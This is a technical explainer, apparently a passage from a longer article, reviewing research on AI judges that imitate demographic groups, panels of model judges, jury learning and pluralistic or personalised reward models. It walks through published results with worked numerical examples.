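Adding a profile brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the groups they were told to imitate. Among the instruction-tuned models, five moved closer, two didn't change and five moved further away. On average, profiles moved instruction-tuned models slightly closer to White raters and to men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black rater moved it 0.30 steps further from Black raters' judgments. Larger models matched people better overall but didn't benefit more from profiles.

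### Why the profiles backfired

Occhipinti and colleagues report how much each profile changed a model's average rating. Subtracting the change for the White profile from the change for the Black profile gives the model's predicted difference between the two groups. The table compares this with the real difference, in points on the five-point scale.

| Task | Black raters minus White raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
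|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.28 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Politeness | +0.12 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Intimacy | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.19 |

On offensiveness, the base models got the difference almost right and the instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by half. On politeness, both got its direction wrong. The exaggeration is clearer for gender, where women rated comments about as offensive as the average person did, but the female profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.16 points. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles trigger a stereotype of who takes offence.

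Both exaggeration and the models' starting point help explain why the Black profile made the match worse, even though Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average. The profile raised the instruction-tuned models' offensiveness ratings by 0.32 points and moved them 0.30 points further from Black raters' ratings, so these models must already have been rating most comments as more offensive than Black raters did. On politeness, the models started too low and profiles usually raised their ratings, which improved the match even for groups that rated emails less polite than average.

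Much of a profile's effect is therefore to make the judge more or less severe, which helps or hurts depending on the judge's original bias. This also weakens the case for base models, because their offensiveness ratings started too high and generally fell when they were given a profile. Instruction-tuned models without a profile still matched people better than base models with one.

### Panels of different models

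Using several different models as judges avoids having to describe a group of raters. In an early version, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) had three small models vote on whether chatbots had answered factual questions correctly. On one set of questions, the panel's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel cost about a seventh as much. Part of the gap in agreement came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa to 0.725.

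These questions had right answers, and the panel was meant to cancel out errors and each model's preference for answers like its own. A panel can only do this if its judges make different errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset, ChaosNLI, has labels from 100 people for every item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

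All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Varying the prompts and temperatures made almost no difference, and letting the judges reason first made their errors slightly more correlated. Choosing models from different developers also helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

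Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide four to six effective votes. The estimate comes from a simulation that draws each label at random from the 100, so it doesn't include people whose shared, lasting tastes would lead them to disagree with the majority on the same items.

### How many people a panel is worth

Correlated errors make a panel's majority less reliable, but a developer may care more about whether the panel's votes split as people's would. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this on ChaosNLI. For each item, they compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of the 100 people who chose it, and added up the squared differences. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would give an equally large error on average.

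If people split 60/40, one person's vote estimates that split as 100/0 or 0/100, with an expected squared error of 0.48. Averaging the votes of m people reduces the expected error to 0.48/m. If all 32 judges choose the majority label, their error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which equals the expected error for 1.5 people.

By this measure, the real panel of 32 was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on three tasks from ChaosNLI. Li and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.5 people at predicting how many people would call an online comment toxic.

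Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different errors. The new panels were more accurate and closer to the split among human raters, but choosing them required human labels. A more varied panel isn't automatically more representative, because its members can differ from one another in ways that people don't.

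### Whether the judges' differences resemble people's

Some evidence suggests that models tend to disagree with one another on the same items that divide people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided human coders. In Kohli's data, the judges' disagreement on an item correlated with people's disagreement at 0.30. On Cong and colleagues' news summaries, however, the cases that divided models were mostly different from those that divided people. The difference may depend on whether people disagree because a text is ambiguous, which models can also detect, or because they want different things.

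Even when a panel of AI judges splits over the same item as people, it may do so for different reasons. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how researchers and four AI judges chose between AI-written answers to scientific questions. With the other measured features held constant, increasing the variety of an answer's sources by one standard deviation made researchers an estimated 1.8 percentage points more likely to prefer it, and the judges 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely. Because every judge exaggerated this preference, no weighted average of the four would match the researchers.

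The judges did differ in other tastes. Having more citations in total made an answer 12.8 points less likely to win with one judge, Skywork, but had no clear effect with two others. Among people, the reduction was 3.5 points. A panel of these models would contain differences in taste, but the share of judges with each taste need not match the share of people who have it.

Some differences between AI judges come from who made them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers written by all four. No judge saw answers it had written itself. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of its support when they competed, and other families' answers 46% on average. This 16-point gap overstates the bias, because Qwen's answers were also popular with the other judges, who gave them 54%. Comparing different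 judges' support for the same answers is fairer, and leaves a preference of about 8 points. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Judges still preferred text from their own model family when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of quality. Familiarity may explain this, because judges found that text easier to predict. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove familiarity caused it. The result may not hold for every panel, since *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that judges rated their own family's answers no differently than other judges did.

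Awuni and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' choice in 55% of comparisons, and in 79% for Gemma. Random errors can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will make two different choices with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Gemma must often have been choosing by position.

When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the competing models, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Neither family preference nor sensitivity to order corresponds to a difference between groups of users, so a split between judges caused by either one is weak evidence of how users would divide.

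### Asking one judge many times

A cheaper way to get different votes is to ask the same judge repeatedly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. For some pairs the verdicts never changed, while for one they were close to an even split. (Yagubyan varied the order of the answers, so a preference for one position probably caused some of the changes.)

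Repeated runs of one AI judge don't represent a population of raters, because the runs don't differ from one another in any lasting way. A judge that picks answer A in 43 of 50 runs is therefore not equivalent to a population in which 86% of people prefer A. By Saravanan and colleagues' formula, the judge's persistent disagreement is zero, since verdicts from two runs differ exactly as often as the judge's own repeated verdicts do. Grouping the runs into imaginary raters doesn't change this, because a run's verdict on one item doesn't help predict its verdict on the next.

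The split also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If a judge gives its verdict as a single word and picks A 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will pick A 75% of the time at 2 and 99% at 0.5, even though the opinions of the people it is meant to represent haven't changed. In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

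Repeated runs help show what one judge usually decides. On average, the majority verdict from 11 runs had a 95% probability of matching the majority verdict from all 50. However, the two judges' usual verdicts agreed on only 22 of 29 pairs, so more runs of one judge wouldn't have shown what the other would decide.

### Building a jury from people's past ratings

A model can learn a person's lasting tastes if that person has rated many items. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained one model to predict how any of 17,280 people would rate the toxicity of a new social media comment. The dataset contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people, and each person had rated at least 20 comments. The model combines a comment's text with what it has learned about the individual rater and about groups the rater belongs to, much as a film recommendation system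 combines a film's features with a viewer's history.

The person running the system then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six men and six women. The system randomly picks raters who fit that description, predicts how each would rate the item and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result and how often the juries disagreed.

The choice of jury can decide whether a comment is removed. Suppose 30% of male raters and 60% of female raters would call a comment toxic, and 70% of the raters in the dataset are men. Overall, 39% of raters would call it toxic. On a jury with equal numbers of men and women, the expected share is 45%. With nine women and three men it is 52.5%, so a majority rule would remove the comment.

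Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators gave non-White raters a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the dataset, and the resulting juries changed 14% of decisions. This shows that the choice of whose views count has practical consequences, though not that the new decisions were better. Jury learning makes a named person responsible for that choice instead of leaving it to whoever happened to label the data.

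The model also predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that makes the same prediction for everyone. Since the jury model learns about individuals, it can predict different votes for two jurors from the same demographic group, rather than assuming that the whole group shares one opinion.

Other researchers have built models with a separate output for each rater, as *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes. The paper also describes earlier work in which a few ratings of highly controversial texts were enough to beat a general model. Reward models conditioned on a user apply this modelling of individuals to training.

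### Showing a judge one person's decisions

A general-purpose AI judge can also use a rater's past decisions without extra training. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recruited 32 trained raters to compare chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Raters could choose either answer or "neutral". For each new comparison, the judge first predicted whether the rater would have a preference and, if so, which answer they would prefer. At each step, its prompt included one to eight of that rater's past decisions.

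Averaged over four judge models and all prompt versions, the examples raised accuracy from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. With examples from other raters instead, accuracy was lower by 2.8 and 4.4 points respectively, so the judge was learning something about the individual rater as well as the task.

Adding each rater's explanation of their decisions, recorded while they watched a replay of their work, helped most. With eight explained examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% accuracy on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, up from 48.2% and 50.0% without examples. Collecting explanations took about five times as long per item as recording clicks and reading times, but adding clicks and reading times usually reduced accuracy.

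PersonaJudge was not significantly better overall than always predicting a rater's own most common choice. When a rater disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged an item, PersonaJudge correctly predicted their choice 36% to 37% of the time. Always predicting the majority would score zero on these items, as He, Qi and colleagues point out, but choosing at random among the three options would score 33%. PersonaJudge has therefore learned little about why individuals dissent.

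How often a rater chose "neutral" carried over between tasks more clearly than any other trait, with a correlation of 0.73 among the ten people who did both tasks. This is a difference in how people use the scale, and the raters who chose "neutral" most often on helpfulness were also the hardest to predict. Nobody judged the same items twice, so we don't know how often raters would repeat their own choices or how much predictions could still improve.

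### How much human data each method still needs

Profiles and panels can produce a verdict without human ratings, but the two methods based on past judgments need ratings from everyone they represent.

| Method | Human data needed to produce verdicts | Where its disagreement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | None | The model's expectations about a group |
| Panel of models | None, unless human labels are used to choose members | Differences between models |
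| PersonaJudge | A pool of 40 decisions per person, preferably with explanations | One person's recent choices |
| Jury learning | About 31 ratings per person on average, plus demographics for choosing jurors by group | Patterns across thousands of people's ratings |

The first two methods cost more than they seem to, because a developer still needs human ratings to find out whether they work. Using 43,402 ratings from 971 people, Occhipinti and colleagues found that profiles moved judges' ratings away from those of some of the groups they were meant to represent. A developer with no ratings from Black raters would have seen only that the judge's answers changed, and could easily have mistaken this for success.

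A panel of AI judges may still be good value for estimating how people would split on a single item. By Lambert's estimates, 32 AI judgments cost less than 32 cents and three human judgments cost at least $3, for roughly the same error on ChaosNLI. But the human error keeps falling as more people answer, so asking 30 people instead of three would cut it to about a tenth, while adding more AI judges of the same kind would hardly reduce the panel's error.

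With jury learning, a developer pays for ratings once, reuses them for every later decision, and can change the jury without collecting new labels. But the jury can't include people who were never in the dataset. The moderators' juries gave non-binary raters 31.5 times their share of the original data, so the predicted views of a few people filled many seats. If those people are unusual members of their group, giving them more seats amplifies the error, and the only remedy is to recruit more raters from that group.

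## Reward models that represent more than one preference

Jury learning predicts each person's ratings separately, but training a chatbot requires a reward. Pluralistic reward models represent several preferences, or a distribution of them, instead of one score. Some can learn from anonymous votes, while others require data showing which votes came from the same person. If raters split 60/40 over two answers, a model with no information about the individual rater can correctly predict at most 60% of the votes, however well it represents the split. A model with some information about the rater can do better, provided the split comes from lasting differences between people.

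### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count theorem, also proposed a way for a reward model to record disagreement. Distributional preference learning replaces an answer's single score with the range of scores that different raters might give it. One version describes this range as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

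Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of comparisons. If A's standard deviation is 3 instead, A wins 62%. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both versions learn from ordinary anonymous comparisons.

The researchers tested whether the method detects that Anthropic's public data mix labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. For the bell-curve version, this share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 with harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 with both. The lower share with both shows that the model detected the conflict without being given any information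 about it. The labels came from real people, but the conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show that the method detects differences in taste.

A developer can use the spread to rank answers more cautiously, by the 1st percentile of their scores instead of the mean. With the categorical version, this cut the share of jailbreaks for which the model scored the harmful answer higher from 32% to 13%. The share for an ordinary reward model was 25%. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

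This caution penalises any answer that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs. In the Pell Grant example, the answer that mentions the grant has a mean utility of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while the answer that omits it has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04. In normal distributions with these values, the 1st percentile is −0.73 for the answer that mentions the grant and −0.01 for the one that omits it. A cautious developer would therefore leave the grant out even if the model had learned everyone's utilities correctly.

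### Why comparisons say little about the spread

Comparisons alone don't fully determine those utilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the win probabilities unchanged. This is fairly harmless on its own, because doubling doesn't change how the answers rank, even when they are ranked by percentile.

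The greater difficulty is that one comparison fits many combinations of quality and disagreement. Raters would split 60/40 if the two means were 0.36 apart and both standard deviations were 1, but also if the means were 1.07 apart and both standard deviations were 3. Separating these cases requires raters to compare the same answers with several others. Four answers to one prompt have four means and four standard deviations. Two of these eight numbers are arbitrary because they only set the zero point and the scale, which leaves six to estimate from six pairs, so four is the smallest number of answers that could be enough. With only two answers per prompt, the model has to extrapolate from similar answers to other prompts. When Fang and colleagues trained a bell-curve model on HelpSteer2, its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, which suggests that it had not separated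 quality from disagreement.

Their remedy is to add "anchor labels", which judge each answer alone against two fixed thresholds, such as "acceptable" and "good". If z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares of people who think the answer passes thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, then:

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of people call an answer at least acceptable and 16% call it good, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares for another answer are 69% and 31%, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so it is equally good on average but more divisive.

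In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from AI scores rather than from people. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek judge scored each answer, and the researchers divided the scores into three bands. The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the votes reflect the same range of opinion, but a single AI score per answer doesn't show a range of human opinion. The fitted spread must therefore partly describe how hard the AI's score is to predict.

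The measured gains are also hard to interpret. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref and anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. A Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% when trained on the vote shares and 75.9% when trained on majority labels. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. The Bradley–Terry models received no anchor labels, so the gain on RewardBench may come from reproducing a stronger model's quality judgments. Training the Bradley–Terry models on the same anchor labels would test this.

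### Protecting the worst-off group

A range of scores for each answer doesn't show which tastes go together. Someone who likes one brief answer will probably like other brief answers, and a complete reward function for each kind of rater can represent this. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit several such functions and then train one policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

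maximise over policies: (lowest average reward of any group) − (penalty for drift)

The method finds groups of raters using a version of expectation-maximisation that assigns each rater wholly to the reward function that best predicts their choices. During policy training, it repeatedly checks which group has the lowest average reward and updates the policy towards that group's preferences. It needs several comparisons from each rater, a record of who made them, and a decision about how many groups to look for.

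All the groups in their experiments were artificial. When GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's. EM sorted all the simulated raters correctly by its fourth round.

The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original model. With a ten-to-one imbalance, the policy trained on a single reward won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The MaxMin policy won 57.5% and 60%. These figures come from 50 prompts, so each could easily be several points too high or too low.

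In another experiment, 80% of artificial raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The MaxMin policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so the same review could please everyone. If each group accepts only its own answer, MaxMin gives each answer half the time, whether the groups split 60/40 or 99/1.

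The formula also compares average rewards between groups, which can't be done using only raters' votes between answers. Adding ten to all of one group's scores fits its votes equally well but makes the group look much better off. A developer first has to choose a common zero point, such as each group's average score for the original model's answers, and that choice can change which group counts as worst off.

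### Matching the share of raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of reward functions without sorting people into groups. The functions have weights that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer that answer. The error is the squared difference between that weight and that share, averaged over pairs.

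For a pair on which 60% of raters prefer A:

| Reward functions | Weight preferring A | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One function that prefers A | 100% | 0.16 |
| Two functions with opposite preferences and equal weights | 50% | 0.01 |
| Two functions with opposite preferences, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% | 0 |
| Five functions with equal weights, three of which prefer A | 60% | 0 |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also represent this split, but strongly optimising its single score makes the policy give A 98% of the time. The developer can instead train one policy for each reward function in a calibrated set and pick a policy at random according to the weights. Each policy can then always give the answer its reward function scores highest, and users will still see A about 60% of the time.

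The method needs several votes on each pair but not the raters' identities, so it can't recover which tastes go together. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer C to D. The two sets below are both perfectly calibrated:

| Preferences | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A and D | 0.2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B and D | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In set 2, everyone who likes A also likes C, whereas in set 1 a third of the people who like A prefer D. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim to find any calibrated set, not necessarily the true one.

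The number of reward functions needed provably depends on the error a developer will tolerate, not on the number of raters. If each of k functions copies a randomly chosen rater, the expected squared error is 0.24/k on a pair of responses that splits raters 60/40, and at most 0.25/k on any pair. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for an average squared error of 0.01. But even with one prompt and exact vote shares, no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated set, one that matches those shares exactly, unless P = NP.

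A calibrated set could include a function with extreme views. Another theorem limits the total weight of such outliers and shows that removing them does limited damage to calibration. But a function counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with raters exceeds twice the lowest possible rate plus a margin that depends on the calibration error. On MultiPref, even a function that always sides with the majority disagrees with 37% of votes. With a calibration error of 0.01, the cut-off would be above 100%, so no function would count as an outlier.

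The researchers train one reward function at a time, each on the error left by the previous ones, and then readjust the weights. They tested this on three datasets with human votes (MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries) and on PersonalLLM, where the votes came from models. Sets of two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six.

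A set of reward functions can easily beat a single function when raters are closely divided. As the first table shows, one function and its exact opposite, equally weighted, reduce the error on a 60/40 pair of answers from 0.16 to 0.01, even though they contain no information about people's views. The same combination beats a function that always follows the majority on any pair of answers where the majority is below 75%. Comparing a calibrated set with the probabilities from one Bradley–Terry model would be a harder test. The researchers do show that the functions in their sets rank answers differently from one another.

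### A reward that depends on the user

If a developer knows who is asking, a reward model can adapt to that person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. One reads a few of a person's past comparisons and produces a short list of numbers, z, that summarises the person's tastes. The other scores an answer using both the answer and z:

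P(A preferred to B, for this user) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A, z) − r(B, z)]))

The first network produces a distribution over z, which is wide when the comparisons reveal little about the person. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises distributions that are far from a shared prior, so the model treats people as typical until their comparisons show otherwise.

The table shows how accurately a small GPT-2 reward model predicted choices with this method, with a single pooled reward, and with distributional preference learning.

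| Data | Pooled reward | Distributional | User-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users who disagree about pets | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two users, one valuing helpfulness and one honesty | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four users, each valuing a different quality | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The researchers constructed all these users from fixed rules, and in the two-user tests shown here they kept only the comparisons on which the users disagreed. A model that ignores the user must be wrong about one of the two on each comparison, so a pooled reward can't do much better than 50% if the users are equally common. The results show that the method can use two to eight answers to tell a few sharply different users apart, but not how much it would help with real people, who agree on many comparisons and sometimes contradict themselves.

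The scale of reward scores can also vary widely between users, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace an answer's raw score with its average predicted chance of beating other answers for that user, which is the user's own Borda count. This puts all users' scores on a scale from 0 to 1 but discards how strongly each person feels.

The method can fail by ignoring the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that with few comparisons per person and a powerful scoring network, z can stop carrying information and the model reverts to a single reward. This happens because the penalty discourages z from encoding anything specific about a person, while the scoring network can already explain many votes without z. The paper's fix is to pair each rater with an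 imaginary one who always makes the opposite choice, and to train the first network to represent the two as opposites. In the experiments, this reduced the problem and improved predictions.

*PAL* (2024) represents each user by an ideal point, as in the political science models, and prefers answers closer to it. In the version that *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes, a user's point is a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes:

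user's ideal point = w₁ × prototype 1 + w₂ × prototype 2 + …

For example, if one prototype's ideal length is 50 words and another's is 250, the ideal length for a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is 110 words. Once training has fixed the prototypes, the model only has to learn the weights for a new user.

### Shared dimensions with personal weights

*LoRe* (2025) drops the ideal point and gives each user a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions:

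r_user(x, y) = w₁ × r₁(x, y) + w₂ × r₂(x, y) + …

The shared functions form a basis for the population's preferences, as red, green and blue light do for the colours on a screen. Everyone's comparisons help train the basis, and a new user's comparisons only have to determine the weights. PAL does something close to this. *SynthesizeMe* scores an answer by multiplying its position by the user's ideal point, dimension by dimension, and adding the results. Because the ideal point is a weighted sum of prototypes, the score is a weighted sum of one reward per prototype, which is LoRe's formula.

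*LoRe* argues that its simpler structure needs fewer learned parameters than PAL or variational preference learning. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) personalises more of the model by adjusting the reward model's internal parameters for each user. Each adjustment is the product of a shared matrix and a personal one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a separate adjustment for each user would need about 16.8 million numbers per user. With eight shared directions, the personal matrix has 32,768 numbers, while LoRe with eight basis functions uses only eight weights per user. Fitting fewer numbers takes fewer comparisons, but LoRe's weights can't represent a preference that its basis functions leave out.

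Fitting the model to votes doesn't determine a unique set of basis functions, so they don't necessarily correspond to individual values such as brevity or caution. For example, a user who gives brevity a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 0.3 has the same reward as one who gives "brevity plus caution" a weight of 0.65 and "brevity minus caution" a weight of 0.35, so either basis would predict the same votes.

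Modelling users separately can also make the dimensions they share easier to learn. If everyone cares about brevity and caution in the same proportion, a learner can recover only that combination from their votes. It can work out both dimensions if the proportions vary. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) turns this idea into a condition on the population. Together, the users' weights must cover every direction in which a mistake about the shared dimensions could change somebody's best answer.

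When the condition holds, a simple method that keeps acting on its current estimates loses a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. Kang proves that when the condition fails, the total loss for every method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that each user's best answer beats the next best by a fixed margin, which excludes users who are nearly indifferent between the two.

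The theorems apply to the users who supplied the comparisons, whereas diversity seems most useful for newcomers. If those users all weigh brevity and caution in the same proportion, a model that has learned only that combination serves them well, but not a newcomer with different weights. The corresponding theorem for an existing dataset doesn't use the diversity condition. The main online simulation had ten artificial users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 per user. Losses levelled off as predicted, but the artificial users satisfied the diversity condition, so the simulation didn't test what happens without diversity.

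### How much difference it makes with real raters

The largest gains in accuracy come from constructed users. Real raters supplied the votes for the comparisons below, though an AI judge supplied the anchor labels.

| Method and test | One pooled reward | Pluralistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning, helpfulness labels | 68.2% | 68.4% (bell curve), 66.2% (categorical) |
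| Anchor labels, trained on MultiPref, tested on PPE-P | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| Anchor labels, trained on HelpSteer3, tested on PPE-P | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| Two groups of raters, Reddit summaries | 52.1% | 53.2% and 52.7% |

Neither distributional preference learning nor anchor labels give the model information about who is asking, so the first three rows aren't evidence against them. Their benefits would have to appear elsewhere, such as in better estimates of how people's preferences are divided.

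The Reddit result from Halpern and colleagues is a fairer test of personalisation than the experiment in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026). Shashidhar and colleagues learned a numerical profile for each of 21 raters, divided the raters into two groups and trained a reward model for each group. Those two models and a pooled model all barely beat chance. In the Reddit data, raters sided with the majority 84% of the time on average, so even a pooled model should be able to do much better than 52%. Shashidhar and colleagues' models had learned too little about anyone's preferences to show whether grouping helps.

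*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM and Community Alignment but modelled a different kind of variation. Its version of direct preference optimization assumes that people lean towards the same answer but differ in how sharply they distinguish between answers, so it captures differences in consistency rather than opposite tastes. On PRISM, it increased the average "preference margin" across demographic groups. This margin is the gap between the log-probabilities that a policy gives to preferred and rejected answers. A larger average margin doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because doubling every gap would double the average without changing which answer the policy favours in any pair.

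Other results for personalised rewards conflict. Kang notes that LoRe and a similar method reportedly beat non-personalised models, while Rezk and colleagues found in 2025 that non-personalised models often do as well or better. This may be because most comparisons reward general quality, on which people largely agree. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) controls for this by pairing answers of equal general quality that differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. Leading reward models did poorly on it, so good results on ordinary benchmarks don't imply that a reward model can adapt to individuals.

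The possible gain from personalisation also depends on how much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. If half of raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, knowing which group a rater belongs to raises prediction accuracy from 60% to 80%. Personalisation doesn't improve accuracy if every rater has the same 60% chance of choosing A, even though the overall split is still 60/40.

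### Deciding how to serve several preferences

Once a model represents several preferences, someone still has to decide what users will see. Halpern and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on pluralism, describe three options. The system can present several answers, either separately or combined into one statement; it can choose the answer that suits the particular user; or it can sample answers in proportion to the population's views. MaxMin adds a fourth option, which is to protect the worst-off group.

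The table compares these options when 60% of users firmly want one of two answers and 40% firmly want the other. It assumes that a personalised system identifies a user's preference correctly 80% of the time.

| Policy | Majority gets its answer | Minority gets its answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's answer | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Match the population | 60% | 40% | 52% |
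| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Serve each user's inferred preference | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Show both answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Personalisation is better than following the majority here only if the system identifies preferences correctly more than 60% of the time. Showing both answers gives everyone the one they prefer, but they also have to read one they didn't want. This suits someone weighing up a difficult decision better than someone who asked for a short reply. Halpern and colleagues recommend matching the population for creative work, where variety is especially valuable.

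Protecting the worst-off makes more sense when a compromise exists. If a third answer gives both groups 70% of the value of their favourite, MaxMin will choose it. That answer's average of 0.7 is also higher than the majority answer's 0.6, so a developer who cared only about the average would choose it too.

None of these methods distinguishes a preference from an error. If a fifth of raters chose a false answer because they didn't check it, a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions would give a fifth of its weight to functions that score the false answer higher, and sampling from the set would show that answer to a fifth of users. So a developer has to decide which questions are matters of taste before using any of these methods. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than mirroring the population, though they warn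 that a seemingly neutral answer can still be framed in a biased way.

### Cost, sparse data and flattery

Representing several preferences can take a lot of compute. *MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin and similar methods for training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning against competing objectives, which can make training unstable. A calibrated set also needs one reward model and one policy for each function, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of functions. The sets can be small, though, since most of the improvement came from the first few functions. User-conditioned models avoid much of the duplication by using a single policy that takes the user's profile as an input. LoRe stores only a few more weights for each added user. *MPO* proposes combining policies after training instead of optimising all the objectives together.

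A harder problem is that most people will make only a few comparisons. Shared dimensions reduce how much the model has to learn about each person, and choosing better questions also helps. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues asked about the comparisons that would reveal most about the user, and needed half as many questions to match the performance of random ones.

Another approach is to learn more from each answer by asking people to explain it. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 people teach a language model what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game about picking apples. Another nine people taught it how a self-driving car should act in moral dilemmas. The system guessed which features mattered to the person, suggested others they might have overlooked, and asked about the case it found most uncertain.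 A language model then read the conversation and judged new cases on that person's behalf. It was 9–12% more accurate than a similar system without the reflective dialogue.

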